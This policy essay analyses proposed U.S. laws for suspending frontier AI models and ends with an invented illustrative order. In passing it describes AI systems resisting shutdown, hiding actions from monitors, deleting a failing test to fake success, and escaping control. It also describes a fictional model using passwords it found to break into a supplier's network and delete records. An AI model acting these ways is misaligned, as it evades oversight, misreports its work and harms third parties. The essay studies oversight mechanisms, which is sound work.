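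Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming the worst row as a precaution, because imagining the end of the world doesn't show that the strictest response is justified. If a regulator stopped every model with a 0.5% chance of the fault, about 199 of every 200 stops would be mistaken. The regulator would probably lose public support, and perhaps its power, long before it stopped a dangerous model.

Waiting for better evidence is also riskier than it was with the MAX. The FAA could still ground the aircraft after a second crash, but suspension may come too late to stop a model that has escaped its developer's control.

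Officials would need the same missing probability to apply a fixed limit on risk, like the FAA's, because they couldn't otherwise tell whether a model was over it. A regulator could act without that probability by agreeing with the developer in advance which events will trigger a stop, as in Intellia's trial plan.

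## Writing a suspension power for frontier AI

Congress has never passed a law on when officials may stop a frontier model, so the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026. Three proposals would create a written procedure. U.S. House members introduced two of them in July 2026, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic drafted the third and was circulating it in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

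None of them is law. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and its last recorded step is the House's referral to committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In September, sources told Semafor that only a separate bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing, had a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

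| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Companies covered | Those earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took over $100 million of computing to develop | Any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
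| First challenge | Within 48 hours, with a decision in 5 days | Within 10 days, with a decision in 30 days |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time |
| Penalty for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

### Who may order a stop

Only Congress can give an agency this power. Mark and Scher explain that under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it regulates something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to strike down a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. In 2024 it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can restrict frontier models in general under existing law. Presidents have used the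 Defense Production Act for AI, but its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence, not to limit access to software.

Both House bills would give the power to a cabinet member. Under the FRONTIER Act, that is the Commerce Secretary, who sent the June letter. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but wouldn't need that official's agreement. Unlike an FDA clinical hold, every order under these bills would be a political appointee's decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could only ask for a stop, and a federal judge would decide.

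Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets up a procedure for suspending a model. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for legally requiring safety disclosures that leading developers already published. The RAISE Act also relies on disclosure and incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties of this kind, and Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

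The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order made on that ground. This would rule out a repeat of the June letter only if officials admitted that catastrophic risk was their reason. They could instead say that they were keeping the model away from foreign spies, which was one of the grounds they gave in June. To prevent that, a drafter would have to limit the export law as well.

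### What has to go wrong first

The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only after one of four things has happened outside structured testing:

- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

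The jailbreak of Fable 5 probably fits none of these, because it was researchers who got past the safeguards and nobody had reported any damage. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so OpenAI could argue that the attack didn't count. The government could reply that the test stopped being internal once it reached somebody else's computers.

The fourth trigger, in contrast, is very broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test so it can report success is pursuing a goal nobody intended. Read literally, the bill would let the government issue an order over this, although the order would have to be proportionate.

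The FRONTIER Act instead addresses harm that has not yet happened. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. It must also come from a single incident, so a model that helped thieves steal $5 million a day would not qualify, even though the losses would exceed $1.8 billion in a year.

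The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which is a lower bar than the word "imminent" suggests. The risk has to exist now, but the disaster might be a year away. This suits a danger like a model that can help design a biological weapon, since nobody can predict when someone will use it. But the bill doesn't say how probable the disaster must be, which leaves the secretary a lot of freedom.

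The bill is also unclear about whether help that rival models offer can justify a suspension. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which might exclude help that anyone can get from another chatbot. But a separate exemption for information people can already find requires a source other than an AI model, so Commerce could argue that a rival's chatbot is no defence. That would let it suspend a model even when attackers could do the same damage with another. A drafter could fix this by requiring the secretary to estimate how much harm the suspension would prevent.

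Anthropic's draft sets the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and requires the risk to be both foreseeable and imminent. In June the company proposed that governments be able to block models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The October wording is narrower, since a risk can be significant without being imminent.

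Whatever the trigger for a suspension, officials have to find out about it. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident, and the FRONTIER Act gives it 72 hours. A company that doesn't report risks a fine of up to $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act. In the earlier example of a hidden incident, reporting cost the company less than hiding it only if the fine was above $810 million. Even at the maximum daily rate, the fine would take more than two years to reach that amount.

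The bill's independent evaluators may do more good than its fines. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator and give it access to records and staff. The evaluator would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. If these requirements raised the chance of discovery from the 10% in that example to 50%, a fine of $90 million would be enough.

### How much to stop

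The June order concerned foreign users but cut off access for everyone. The AI Kill Switch Act is meant to prevent this by requiring companies to build controls in advance. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, end access for all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The bill also directs the government to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The term appeared in *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams that draws on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. It describes steps a developer could take after release, from limiting certain users or features to withdrawing the model. The steps in the bill are to slow the system down or limit access, disable a capability, suspend the system, or shut it down. Customers who depend on the system could move to a backup or an earlier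 version.

These steps work only while the developer controls access. The bill covers companies that offer AI through a hosted service or something similar, so a developer that only publishes its weights may fall outside it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an order can apply to particular users, purposes or ways of accessing a model. It can also depend on safeguards. For example, Commerce could prohibit using a model to write attack code unless a specified filter is running. An order can cover development and internal use too.

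An order would also cover versions made by retraining the suspended model, so the developer couldn't escape it with a small update and a new name. It would bind anyone who knows about the order and helps the developer evade it, probably including a cloud company that keeps selling access to the model.

### How long an order lasts and who reviews it

The FRONTIER Act starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination of danger. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The company then has 10 days to apply for a hearing, and a decision is due within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the government must share everything it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

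A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the stop, the secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. These time limits make the government justify each extension, whereas Cruise's suspension could continue without a new decision.

But no court can review a provisional order until the secretary issues a final one, unless the company claims the law itself is unconstitutional. The June halt lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without a judge considering the evidence. The hearing officer is no substitute for a judge, because the secretary chooses the officer.

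The AI Kill Switch Act has faster deadlines but a weaker review. The company asks the secretary who issued the order to reconsider, and if the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but the bill gives the court no deadline. Since the order never expires, it would stay in force if the court were slow.

Limiting court review could create a free speech problem. A government rule that restricts speech in advance is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher expect that if AI models count as speech, courts would treat limits on their release as administrative prior restraints. These are generally lawful if they come with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. The FRONTIER Act does fairly well on the burden of proof, but a developer ordered to stop could argue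 that 45 days is too long to wait for a court.

The legal test also depends on the reason for an order. A content-neutral restriction needs only to be substantially related to an important government interest, and may not need the four safeguards. One that targets particular subjects must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An order that stops a model from breaking into computers is therefore much safer legally than one that stops it from discussing how break-ins work. Mark and Scher also point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States, so it might not have to prove that an AI disaster is close.

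### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft avoids the delay in court review by requiring a judge to approve a stop before it takes effect. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. This is the strongest protection against a stop ordered on weak evidence or for political reasons. But Commerce would have to assemble a detailed case while the danger continued, and a judge who knows little about AI couldn't simply rely on the experts.

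Safety advocates objected strongly. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the judge must consider how a stop would harm the developer, its users and the public (C in the break-even rule), but has no matching instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model in use (H). The imbalance is a little less serious than it sounds, because Commerce would already have shown a risk of more than $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties.

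Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, criticised the draft's rules for evaluators. Evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and the developer would choose and pay them. He expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks. The draft also does not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim does think its provisions on security and on models that escape containment are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

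An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer reply to critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft put some of Anthropic's existing ideas into legal language and left out others it would like to see in law. He also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz answered that even as an opening offer, the draft could anchor Congress to a weak law.

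### What ends an order

The FRONTIER Act requires every order to state the criteria for lifting it and to describe a repair if one would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the order once the company meets those criteria or the risk is no longer imminent. The secretary must also answer a request to lift the order within 14 days, about half the FDA's deadline for answering a company on clinical hold.

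But the bill doesn't require the criteria to be measurable. An order could ask for "adequate safeguards" and leave the company unsure what it has to do, as California's rules do with robotaxi companies. The AI Kill Switch Act has no criteria for return. It requires an audit to check that the company has obeyed the stop, but it doesn't require anyone to check a repair or decide when the service can resume.

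A general rule that set one test for all models might be out of date before it took effect. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule, followed by 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. That is as much as 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this process. Regulators could also keep up by writing a specific test into each order and using the general rule only for procedure.

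### The case against the power

A suspension power may do damage even when unused, because it creates uncertainty. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer predict that companies facing arbitrary and unexplained stops will delay new models and deprive the public of useful tools. Publishing the criteria for suspensions and the reasons for each one would partly answer this objection. But a company might still hold back a model if a preliminary determination could cut it off from its customers for 45 days.

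Political abuse is a more serious danger. Before the June order, Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration over export controls and state AI laws, and it supported Democratic candidates, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. A federal judge in California had also granted it a preliminary injunction in March in its dispute with the Pentagon (LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*). This history shows why a company might not trust a cabinet member to judge its product fairly, though it doesn't prove that politics caused the June order.

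A secretary could use a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act to punish a company without winning in court. If a stop costs $5 million a day, the order could cost the company $225 million before a judge saw it. The bill requires notice to Congress within three days and forbids a second provisional order based on the same facts. But while the government must publish final orders, it doesn't have to publish provisional ones, so the public might not learn the reasons for them. A quick outside review of whether an emergency exists, like the one for FAA certificate orders, would be better.

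Officials could still abuse the export powers used in June if these bills were rejected. The Cato Institute (2026) strongly criticised the June order and concluded that the order strengthened the case for Congress to pass a framework for governing AI. A law that limits officials to one procedure could leave them with less power than they have claimed under export law.

### An illustrative order

The company, incident and law in this illustrative order are invented. The law lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that is likely to cause serious harm before a hearing can finish.

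On 22 February 2027, a clinic asked Hartwell 4, a hosted model that can run commands on customers' computers, to repair its appointment software. The model found a password in an old file, used it to enter a supplier's network and deleted records there. Hartwell AI, the developer, reported this two days later. Its logs for 1 to 24 February show that the model came across passwords 6,000 times and used them without permission in 12 of those cases.

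**Finding.** The model misuses about one in 500 of the passwords it finds, which works out to one misuse every two days. At that rate, the chance of another case within a week is 97%. Some of Hartwell's customers are hospitals and power companies, where a deleted file could endanger lives.

**Scope.** From 6 p.m. on 1 March, Hartwell must stop the model from running commands on customers' computers. The model may still answer questions and write code for people to run themselves. Hospitals, utilities and emergency services have until 8 March to move to an earlier version, and until then a person must approve each command. Hartwell may test the model's ability to run commands only on computers with no internet connection. The order also covers retrained versions of the model and cloud companies that sell access to it.

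| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The secretary gives Hartwell written reasons and publishes a summary |
| 3 March | Deadline for the secretary to hand over the evidence, and for Hartwell to dispute the emergency |
| 8 March | A judge from outside the department decides whether there is an emergency; if not, the restriction stops until the hearing decision |
| 18 March | Hearing, at which the secretary must prove the finding |
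| 25 March | Written decision, which either side can take to court |
| 15 April | The order expires unless the secretary makes a new finding |
| 14 July | Latest expiry of a first renewal |

Hartwell can apply to return the model to service at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. An independent laboratory will run the repaired model through 48,000 varied tasks based on customers' real work, each with a password the model can access. The model passes if it uses a password without permission no more than once.

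A model that misused one password in 10,000 would have less than a 5% chance of passing, while one that misused one in 100,000 would have a 92% chance. A test that allowed no failures in 30,000 tasks would catch the first model about as often, but would reject the second about a quarter of the time.

The model might still behave better in the laboratory than at work, so Hartwell must report every unauthorised use of a password for 90 days after the model returns. Two cases in that period bring the restriction back. If the model comes across passwords as often as it did in February, a misuse rate of one in 10,000 would bring the restriction back about two-thirds of the time, and a rate of one in 100,000 about 2% of the time.
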